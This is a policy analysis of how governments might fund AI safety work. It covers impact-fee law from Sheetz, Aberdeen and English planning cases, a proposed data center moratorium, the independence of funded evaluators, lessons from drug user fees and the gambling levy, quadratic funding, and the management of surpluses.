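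The court did not decide how closely a fee on a whole class of buildings must be tailored to each building. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the same rules should apply whether a fee covers one owner or many. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by two others, stressed that the ruling did not prohibit fees based on reasonable formulas. When the case returned to California, the Court of Appeal agreed with Gorsuch about the rules but upheld the fee. It compared the fee with the effects of new single-family homes in Sheetz's part of the county, not just his house.

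The County of El Dorado's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains how the county had arrived at the amount. Its experts forecast 20 years of growth, listed the road projects that growth would require and subtracted expected grants and other funding. They divided the remaining cost among eight zones, and then among types of building according to the number of vehicle trips each type generates. In simplified form, the calculation is

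fee = (cost of road work for new development / new trips) × trips from this building

If $10 million of road work serves 5,000 new daily trips, each trip costs $2,000, and the developer of a house that generates ten trips owes $20,000. The fee for a commercial building depends heavily on its category. In Sheetz's zone, the developer of a 500,000-square-foot data center would have owed $340,000 if it were classed as a warehouse (68 cents a square foot), but $4.16 million if it were classed as general commercial space ($8.32 a square foot).

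Sheetz also argued that the county had shifted 84 percent of the traffic costs caused by new commercial buildings onto new homes. The Court of Appeal replied that he had misread the figure, which is the share of the whole program's cost that new homes pay. New homes directly caused about 60 percent of that cost, and they caused more indirectly because new residents need shops, which attract their own traffic. A county could try the same reasoning about indirect effects for AI, since data centers make larger models possible and larger models create risks. But engineers can count the cars entering a shopping center, and no one has a comparable way to measure how much catastrophic risk each megawatt of data center capacity adds.

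The county's victory is also a weak precedent. The California Supreme Court depublished the opinion, so other litigants can't cite it, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case again. In *Sheetz after Sheetz*, Hodges (2026) points instead to *Alliance for Responsible Planning v. Taylor*, a California ruling that remains binding. That ruling struck down another part of the same county's program, which made new development pay for cumulative traffic improvements beyond its own effects. Hodges works for the foundation that represented Sheetz, so his view of the law favors property owners, but the ruling is a clear problem for a local AI safety fund. If existing data centers have 900 megawatts of capacity and a new one adds 100, the new builder shouldn't have to pay for the risks of all 1,000.

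ABAG's *The Sheetz Decision & What It Means for Impact Fees* (2025), guidance for local governments in the San Francisco Bay Area, warns that the 2024 Sheetz ruling could lead to more legal challenges. Poor records can also force governments to refund fees. Hodges reports that El Dorado County agreed to refund about $9.5 million in traffic fees from 2015 and 2016, in a separate case where a court found that the county had not made the regular findings state law requires to justify keeping the money.

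### The Aberdeen transport fund

The closest British precedent for a shared safety fund concerns roads in Scotland. In February 2013, the planning authority for the Aberdeen region drafted guidance for a Strategic Transport Fund. Developers in four growth areas would pay into the fund, and the authority would spend the money on transport projects needed because of the region's growth. The authority had a study of the combined effects of the planned development to support the charge.

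The Elsick Development Company, the developer of a new settlement called Chapelton, objected that its contribution was out of proportion to the infrastructure its project required. The Press and Journal's *Queen's cousin wins landmark legal ruling against Aberdeen and Aberdeenshire councils* puts the disputed payment at £7.5 million. The company signed an agreement to contribute, but with a clause that it would owe nothing if the guidance was found invalid. An official appointed by the Scottish government to examine the plan had also criticized the fund, finding that the authority had not shown a clear and direct relationship between the developments that paid and the infrastructure they would pay for. The authority revised its list of projects and adopted the guidance anyway. Scotland's highest civil court then struck down the guidance.

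The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the authority's appeal in *Aberdeen City and Shire Strategic Development Planning Authority v Elsick Development Company* (2017). The court accepted that several developments can share the cost of infrastructure they jointly make necessary, provided that each site contributes to the need. But the Aberdeen fund didn't tie a developer's money to projects that the developer's own site affected. Suppose a housing estate adds a fifth of the new traffic at two junctions and almost none at eight others. The authority can charge the developer for part of the work at the two junctions, but it can't put the money into a fund for rebuilding all ten.

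The UK Supreme Court gave two reasons for its decision. First, Scottish planning law allows these agreements only for purposes related to the development and use of the site, which excludes paying for infrastructure with no more than a trivial connection to it. Second, that lack of connection made the promised payment irrelevant to whether the company should get permission, and an authority can't make an irrelevant payment a condition of permission. Developers could opt out of the fund, but the court didn't accept that this made the scheme voluntary in any real sense. The authority also couldn't make the payment relevant by including it in its development plan.

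A shared AI safety fund would be harder to connect to individual developments than the Aberdeen fund. Every housing estate adds cars to at least some of the region's roads. A data center that stores medical scans or processes card payments may contribute nothing to the risk from frontier models, yet it would pay for research into that risk. Even if a site trained such a model, the council would have to show that the funded research had more than a trivial connection to that site.

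### English rules and the alternative to bargaining

Cornerstone Barristers' *Supreme Court Reviews Planning Obligations* (2018) explains that the Aberdeen ruling matters outside Scotland because the laws on planning agreements are comparable. In England, regulation 122 of the Community Infrastructure Levy Regulations 2010 also allows a council to count a developer's promise as a reason to grant permission only if the promise is necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms, directly related to the development, and fairly and reasonably related to it in scale and kind.

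A new road junction outside a data center can meet all three conditions, but a general payment for alignment research would have difficulty meeting any of them. The payment would not reduce the building's noise or water use, the research could concern models trained on another continent, and the council has no standard for judging whether £500,000 or £50 million is fair.

Developers can't solve the problem by offering money voluntarily. In *R (on the application of Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd* (2019), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a council should not have counted a developer's promise of annual donations to a community fund in favor of its proposed wind turbine in Gloucestershire, because the donations had no connection with the use of the land. UKSCBlog's *Case Comment* describes the promise as, in effect, an attempt to buy planning permission. A could still give money to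 safety researchers, but the gift should not help it get a permit.

The Community Infrastructure Levy lets English councils charge developers without negotiating with each one. A council publishes a rate per square meter of new floor space and doesn't have to prove a link between each building and what the levy funds. At £80 a square meter, a data center of 50,000 square meters would owe £4 million. But a council has to spend the levy on infrastructure that supports the development of its area, such as roads, schools and flood defenses. A laboratory that studies how models deceive their testers would be hard to justify as infrastructure of this kind. Floor space is also a poor measure of AI risk, since a company can replace old chips with much faster ones without expanding the building.

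### The same calculation for electricity and for AI

Suppose an $80 million upgrade to the electricity grid will serve four new sites with a combined demand of 400 megawatts. Company A's data center will use 100 megawatts, a quarter of the total, so A owes $20 million. The charge has a clear nexus to the project because the new sites are the reason for the upgrade, and it is proportional to A's use. If $16 million of the work would have been needed anyway to replace old equipment, A owes a quarter of the remaining $64 million, or $16 million.

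Even this calculation depends on a forecast, because a builder may reserve 100 megawatts and use only 40. In 2025, Ohio's utility regulator addressed that risk by approving a tariff that requires large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. A site that reserves 100 megawatts pays for at least 85, so other customers are less likely to have to pay for equipment built for a project that failed. Builders also provide benefits on or near their sites. Plans for a large data center campus in Havering, on the eastern edge of London, include an ecology park.

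Now try the same calculation for a model. Suppose A's next model will add $100 million a year in expected harm across the United States, and the new site will supply 10 percent of the compute used to train it. The site's share of the harm is $10 million. The county has 340,000 residents, about 0.1 percent of the national population. If the harm is spread evenly, the site's effect on the county is

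$100 million × 10% × 0.1% = $10,000 a year

The county would have to defend every number in that calculation, and it has no good source for any of them. A applies for the permit years before it decides what to run in the building. A 100-megawatt site might be used to train a frontier model for three months, to answer customers' questions for the next three and then to host a bank's software. A property company that builds the site to rent out may not know its tenants yet. A could also train one model across several sites, or move the work if one of them has a fault, so the 10 percent share could be zero by the time the model is ready. Experts also dispute estimates of the expected harm, as they do with any risk-based charge.

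If the county charged only for the local share, the $10,000 a year would barely cover the cost of calculating the charge. Charging the full $10 million would make the site pay for harm to people in other states, who have no vote in the county and would probably receive none of the money.

Local permits already deal with some distant harms. California's environmental law, for example, makes agencies consider a project's greenhouse gas emissions, which warm the whole planet. This suggests that the county's requirement need not fail just because the harm is distant. But a builder can offset its emissions ton for ton, while AI risk has no comparable unit, so the county cannot tell how much safety research would offset the risk from 100 megawatts of computing.

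Promises to reduce harm must also be enforceable. In January 2026 the British government conceded a legal challenge to its approval of a data center at Woodlands Park in Buckinghamshire, because it had relied on measures to limit environmental harm without making them binding on the developer. Noise barriers and generators are much easier to specify in a permit than "safe AI". If a council approved a site because its operator promised to train only well-tested models, the permit would have to define the tests and name someone able to check them.

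### Stopping construction until Congress acts

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would tie data center construction to AI safety much more directly. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until new laws meet a list of conditions. The laws must require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". They must also protect workers, share the industry's wealth with the public, prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and allow affected communities to reject those data centers. The moratorium would end only when one of those laws expressly ended it.

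The definition of an AI data center is broad. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts, whatever it computes, that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses certain kinds of liquid cooling. A 100-megawatt center that only renders animated films could easily qualify.

Unlike an exaction, the bill requires no contribution from builders, and no amount of spending on safety would get them a permit. This removes the problem of calculating a fair share, but a careful developer would wait as long as a careless one. Developers could keep training new models in existing data centers in the meantime, so the bill would limit the growth of computing power without directly making any model safer.

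A temporary ban on building would also face a different constitutional test. Under the principles restated in *Sheetz*, a limit on land use is generally not a taking of property if it is reasonably necessary for a substantial public purpose, unless it removes too much of the land's value or upsets what the owner reasonably expected when investing. Companies forced to stop work on half-finished buildings would have the best case for compensation.

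*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists nine cosponsors for the bill at its introduction on June 24. Three months earlier, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Associated Press, via WRTV, 2026) described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber. That assessment predates the November elections, so it is not a reliable guide to the next Congress.

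### Conditions that might survive

A county has a better chance if it asks for measures against risks at the site. Thieves might try to steal chips or drives that contain model weights, and an attack on the building could endanger its staff and neighbors. The county could reasonably require secure fences, controlled entry and an emergency plan agreed with the police and fire service. A sudden loss of 100 megawatts of demand can disturb the local electricity supply, so a tested procedure for shutting down gradually would also have a local purpose.

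Some of these conditions may not need to pass the exaction tests. In Sheetz's U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the tests apply only if the demand would be a taking that required compensation outside the permit process. The County of El Dorado notes that the court did not decide whether the traffic fee would be such a taking. A rule that every data center must have a secure entrance looks like an ordinary building regulation, because the owner keeps the entrance and the government takes neither land nor money.

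A county could instead ask A to reserve 5 percent of the site's chips for outside safety researchers to use for free. This could count as taking A's property, because *Sheetz* cites an earlier case in which the government took farmers' property by requiring them to hand over part of their crop. Computing time is less tangible than a crop, so a court might treat the two differently. Still, A would be giving up the use of valuable equipment, and the county would again have to connect the demand to some effect of the building.

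The table gives likely results for a 100-megawatt site. They assume that the authority has normal planning powers and no special law on AI.

| Condition | Connection with the site | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a grid upgrade, for a quarter of its capacity | Direct and measurable | Lawful |
| Secure entry and an emergency plan | Protects the building and its neighbors | Probably lawful |
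| A procedure for reducing power demand gradually | Protects the local electricity supply | Probably lawful |
| Notice when the operator or main use changes | Helps emergency services and utilities plan | Possibly lawful, if the county limits it to what they need |
| Five percent of computing time for safety researchers | Little or none | Probably unlawful |
| $5 million for alignment research | Little or none | Very probably unlawful |

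Physical security makes a modest but useful contribution to AI safety. A stolen model could end up with someone who removes its safeguards, so protecting the building where the weights are stored also protects people far away. But physical security does very little to reduce the risk from D's published model.

### The case for a national charge

A national charge would avoid most of these legal problems, because a tax need not match the effects of any particular building. In *Koontz*, the Supreme Court said it was beyond dispute that taxes and user fees are not takings, although it can be hard to tell a tax from an exaction. Under the rules for levies already described, Congress could charge A for training a model wherever the chips are, without waiting for A to need a building permit.

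A national levy could also bill AI developers directly, without charging data center tenants that don't develop AI. If a property company builds a data center and rents it to D, a permit condition charges the property company, which has no control over whether D publishes its weights. The property company might add the cost to the rent, but it would charge a hospital the same rent.

Local charges could also count the same risk many times. Suppose developer A uses ten sites in ten counties to train a model with $10 million of expected harm. If each county charges for the whole risk, A pays $100 million. Charging a tenth each would give the right total, but only if all ten counties agree on the size of the risk and on A's use of each site. A county could also lower its charge to draw business from the other nine, which would not make the model any safer.

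The best argument for local conditions is that counties can act now, while Congress may take years. Counties also have unusual leverage, since a developer can't hide a 100-megawatt building or move it once it is finished. But the exaction cases are meant to control that leverage, and a county that lost in court might have to refund the money years after spending it.

Local permits could still help a national agency collect its charge, because they show where large data centers are and how much power they can draw. A 100-megawatt site can use at most 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year. If developer A reported training that needed only 50,000 megawatt-hours at a site that had used 800,000, the agency would have reason to ask what the rest was for. The Senate bill would make the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy use, and Congress could adopt that requirement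 without stopping construction.

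## Holding and spending the money

Once A, B, C and D have paid their $100 million, somebody has to hold the money, choose who receives it and decide what to do with anything left over. A dispute about outside evaluators raised the same questions in the fall of 2026. President Trump and most of the largest American technology companies supported putting evaluators inside AI developers, but nobody had settled who would pay them. CNBC (2026) quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that auditors must ask themselves "Is my business going to dry up?" before they publish an unfavorable report.

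### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic decided to pay directly. On September 18 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, compared with $100 million for the safety budget in the example. Direct payment can also start immediately, without legislation.

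But Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, should accept no payment that depends on their findings, and should be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

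METR plans to use its own money for its work at Anthropic, and it took no payment from OpenAI for examining the attack on Hugging Face. It can afford this because its donors have recently pledged more than five times the $13.6 million it received in 2024. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that charitable funding makes an evaluator independent. Some of the billionaires who fund the charities also invest in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react to a similar arrangement for inspecting BP and Shell. He documents these relationships but does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. Appearances matter too, though, because METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning of a conflict.

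A compulsory levy would remove some of this pressure, because a developer can't stop paying it after a harsh report, but other kinds would remain. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that SecureBio, one of Anthropic's evaluators, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a reason to please the developer, whoever paid its fees.

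### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly moved half of 473 plants to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, and an independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of their readings without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

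Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Under the new system, false reports of this kind were 80 percent less likely, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The cheating therefore came largely from how the plants hired and paid auditors.

Gujarat already certified its auditors and could strike off dishonest ones. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did not prevent the false reports, and AI legislation could run into the same problem. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would rely on independent verification organizations, which are private groups that the government licenses to test AI companies. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit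 Fathom helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the companies' favor. Licensed evaluators might do the same if the developers still chose and paid them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so nobody knows how much the central pool would have achieved without the repeat readings. An AI fund should copy both the pool and the repeat readings. It could pay a second team to repeat one in five tests, though a judgment about whether a model hides its intentions is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Random assignment would also be difficult at first because there are few qualified evaluators, and METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

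### Who should hold the fund?

Koivula and Tlaie would give the money to an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. They would also change the assessor after a set period. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Putting a nonprofit in charge should reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money. But the contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the nonprofit's choice of assessor could stop contributing.

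The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would fund the system. The Federation would leave the audits to private firms partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. The opt-in fee is the proposal's weak point, because the developer with the most to hide could stay out.

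Evaluators funded by taxes do not need developers' money, but they depend on politicians, who have kept the American testing center's budget small. A compulsory levy would be safer if the law put the money in a separate account and gave the people who spend it fixed terms, so that neither developers nor ministers could easily remove them.

New York has combined donations with state oversight. The Center for AI Responsibility and Research, its new testing center at Binghamton University, will also help DIGIT review the safety plans that developers submit, according to The Paypers (2026). The center's $55 million in donations and capital would provide $11 million a year if spread over five years, about as much as the federal center receives. If the university instead invested all of it and spent 4 percent a year, the center would have $2.2 million a year, enough for six technical staff at $350,000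 each.

The center will therefore need another source of money to test many frontier models. New York's charge on developers could probably pay for the center's reviews for DIGIT, since those reviews are part of administering the RAISE Act, but not for its independent research. Given the complaints about METR, the center should also publish its donors' names and the donors' investments in AI companies.

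### Drug companies and the agency they pay for

American drug companies have paid for the review of their own products since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to reduce long delays. In fiscal 2025 the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Industry fees now fund nearly half of the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

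The fees sped up approvals. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The evidence on safety is mixed. The same report found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after it. This small difference varied with the years compared. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs.

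Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before the law's review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections, but a follow-up study in 2012 reached a similar conclusion. This suggests that the deadlines did more harm than the fees. An AI testing agency could charge A for a test without promising a result within 30 days.

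Industry influence is harder to measure. No single drug company can cut the agency's budget, but Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the agency first negotiates its performance goals with the industry. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18 percent of the drug reviewers who responded said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations, though the survey does not show that the pressure came from companies or was related to the fees. An AI levy could avoid such negotiations if the AI agency set its own testing standards and developers could comment only in public.

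The drug law also guards against a government cutting its own funding when a levy arrives. Suppose taxpayers give an AI testing agency $60 million a year. If a levy adds $100 million and the legislature then cuts its own contribution to $10 million, the agency gains only $50 million. The FDA can collect its drug fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a minimum that rises with inflation. But protecting one program can hurt others. Congress's auditor found that the FDA had shifted staff away from work the fees didn't cover.

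A cost-recovery fee is supposed to move the cost from taxpayers to developers, so a cut in the agency's taxpayer funding may be intended. But the cut is a failure if the legislature promised additional safety work. The public could see whether funding was cut if the agency published a yearly statement of its income from all sources, with the years before the levy for comparison.

### Who should choose the projects?

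Britain changed how it pays for work on gambling harm partly because of doubts about who controlled the money. Gambling companies had to donate to research, prevention and treatment, but the rules set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. The money was unpredictable, and many researchers and doctors did not want to depend on the industry. In 2022 the health service in England stopped accepting money from GambleAware, the main charity distributing the donations, partly because some patients were uneasy about using services funded by gambling companies.

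A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies pay a percentage of what their customers lose, starting at 0.1 percent. Betting shops and physical casinos pay 0.5 percent, and online betting and casino companies pay the highest rate, 1.1 percent. The government expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. A public research agency awards the research grants, and gambling companies have no say in them.

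An AI levy should have that same separation, because researchers may avoid offending the people who pay them even if nobody asks them to. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that studies of drugs and medical devices sponsored by the manufacturer were about 1.3 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions as other studies. A levy makes bias toward the industry less likely but doesn't prevent it, because a grant panel may still prefer projects that the industry will welcome.

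Such avoidance would be hard to detect, because studies that were never done leave no record. The fund could publish a summary of every proposal it rejects, with its reasons, and require researchers to register their plans before they begin. If independent researchers regularly found flaws in A's safeguards over five years while researchers with levy grants found none, somebody should examine how the panel makes its choices.

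### Quadratic funding

Trout, whose indemnity fees would charge developers for risks that nobody can insure, wants developers to help choose the research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would donate to the ones they liked, and the government would add money according to a method called quadratic funding. For a project with n donors who give c₁, c₂ and so on,

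total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and the government pays the difference between this total and the donations. If four developers each give $1 million, the square roots are 1,000 each and add up to 4,000. The total is therefore $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the total is also $4 million, so the government adds nothing. The formula rewards projects that several developers value.

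It also deals with the problem that each developer waits for the others to pay. An extra dollar from one developer raises the project's total by the sum of the square roots of all the contributions, divided by the square root of that developer's own contribution. If four developers give equal amounts, the increase is $4. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only 25 cents to it. That dollar is then worth $1 to the four together, so the project receives the amount that makes sense for them as a group.

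The formula assumes that the donors are separate and act independently. The table shows how a dishonest developer could exploit it.

| Gifts to one project | Total given | Total under the formula | The government adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million from developer A | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| $1 million each from A, B, C and D | $4 million | $16 million | $12 million |
| $1 million each from four companies that A secretly controls | $4 million | $16 million | $12 million |
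| $1,000 each from 1,000 employees whom A secretly repays | $1 million | $1 billion | $999 million |

Two real developers can also cheat by trading support. Suppose A and B would each give $2 million to their own favorite project. Each project would receive that $2 million and no public money. If each developer instead agrees to split its $2 million equally between the two projects, each project receives $4 million. The government then pays half of the $8 million total, although neither developer cares about the other's project.

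Trout acknowledges that the method must be defended against collusion and fraud. A rule that counts each corporate group as one donor would stop the fake companies and the employee gifts. Trades are harder to detect, and four companies can easily arrange one. The government also needs to limit its spending. If the $100 million budget sets aside $20 million for research, the honest project in the second row would use $12 million of that.

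Even without cheating, the quadratic funding formula gives nothing to a project that no developer supports, which might include a study of whether D should have published its weights. Trout expects the indemnity fees to give developers a reason to fund research that protects the public. They would have much less reason to do so under an ordinary levy. Quadratic funding might suit shared tools, such as testing software that all four developers need, but an independent panel should decide which research to fund when the findings could embarrass the developers.

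### What may the money pay for?

Earmarking a tax means reserving its revenue for a particular purpose. O'Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, compares an earmarked AI tax to the American gasoline tax, which pays for highways. He suggests six possible uses, including grid upgrades, worker training and AI safety research. If a legislature divided $100 million equally among the six, safety research would receive less than $17 million. A government that justifies a levy by the danger of AI should spend the revenue on fewer purposes.

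The list of permitted uses can also be too short. Until 2002 the FDA could not use its drug fees to monitor drugs after approving them, even though the fees helped it approve drugs faster. An AI levy that paid only for tests before release would have a similar gap, since people may discover a model's dangerous uses months later. The law could assign a share of the money to each broad purpose, as Britain did with its gambling levy, and let the fund move perhaps a tenth of the money between purposes each year.

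### What happens to a surplus?

The American Nuclear Waste Fund is the standard cautionary example of a government collecting money faster than it can use it. Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold, and in return the government promised to start taking away their used fuel in 1998. The fee raised about $750 million a year. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the Obama administration abandoned the project, and the United States still has no permanent place to put the fuel.

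In November 2013 a federal appeals court told the Energy Department to ask Congress to set the nuclear waste fee at zero. The department had estimated that the program might end with between a $2 trillion deficit and a $4.9 trillion surplus, and the court considered that range useless for deciding whether the fee was too high. Collection stopped in May 2014. The fund has since grown with interest to more than $40 billion. Taxpayers have separately paid the power companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government did not take the spent fuel.

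The fees arrived automatically, but Congress had to approve the spending each year within the same limits as other programs. Leaving the money unspent also made the federal deficit look smaller. An AI fund could have the same problem if it collected money for a national testing laboratory and legislators then argued for ten years about where to build it.

If the fund publishes its balance, anyone can see it rising. The law can also make the charge fall automatically when the balance gets too large. The FDA, for example, must lower its drug fees if its reserve exceeds 14 weeks of operating costs. For a $100 million AI program, 14 weeks of costs is about $27 million. Under the same rule, a fund that ended a year with $40 million would charge developers $13 million less the next year, and A's share would fall from $50 million to $43.5 million.

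Money already promised to researchers should not count toward the limit, because a good project may take three or four years. Otherwise the fund would have a reason to spend its balance quickly on weak projects. Trout also recommends that his program expire unless the government renews it. An expiry date would force a review, though it would also give developers a chance to lobby for weaker rules in return for supporting renewal.

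### When safety work depends on the industry's growth

A levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue gives the people it funds a stake in the industry's success. Britain's gambling levy has this flaw, because the money for treatment falls if people gamble less. Suppose a new law delays several AI models, and the four developers' combined revenue drops from $100 billion to $80 billion. A 0.1 percent levy would then raise $80 million instead of $100 million, perhaps at a time when the government needed more testers to enforce the delay. Researchers and testers might hesitate to recommend a restriction if they would lose their grants or jobs as a result.

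Warning signs would include grant recipients lobbying against limits on AI, or an agency whose budget plans work only if AI revenue keeps growing. The simplest remedy is to set a fixed total and divide it among the developers. After the fall in revenue, the rate would rise to 0.125 percent and the fund would still receive $100 million. If revenue doubled instead, developers would not automatically pay $200 million into a fund that might have no good use for it.

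A fixed total can become too small as prices and the number of models rise. Congress has not raised the federal gasoline tax since 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly had to add general tax money to the highway fund. An AI agency could recalculate its total each year from the number of models it has to test and the cost of testing them. If a law reduced the number of new models, the agency's income and workload would both fall.
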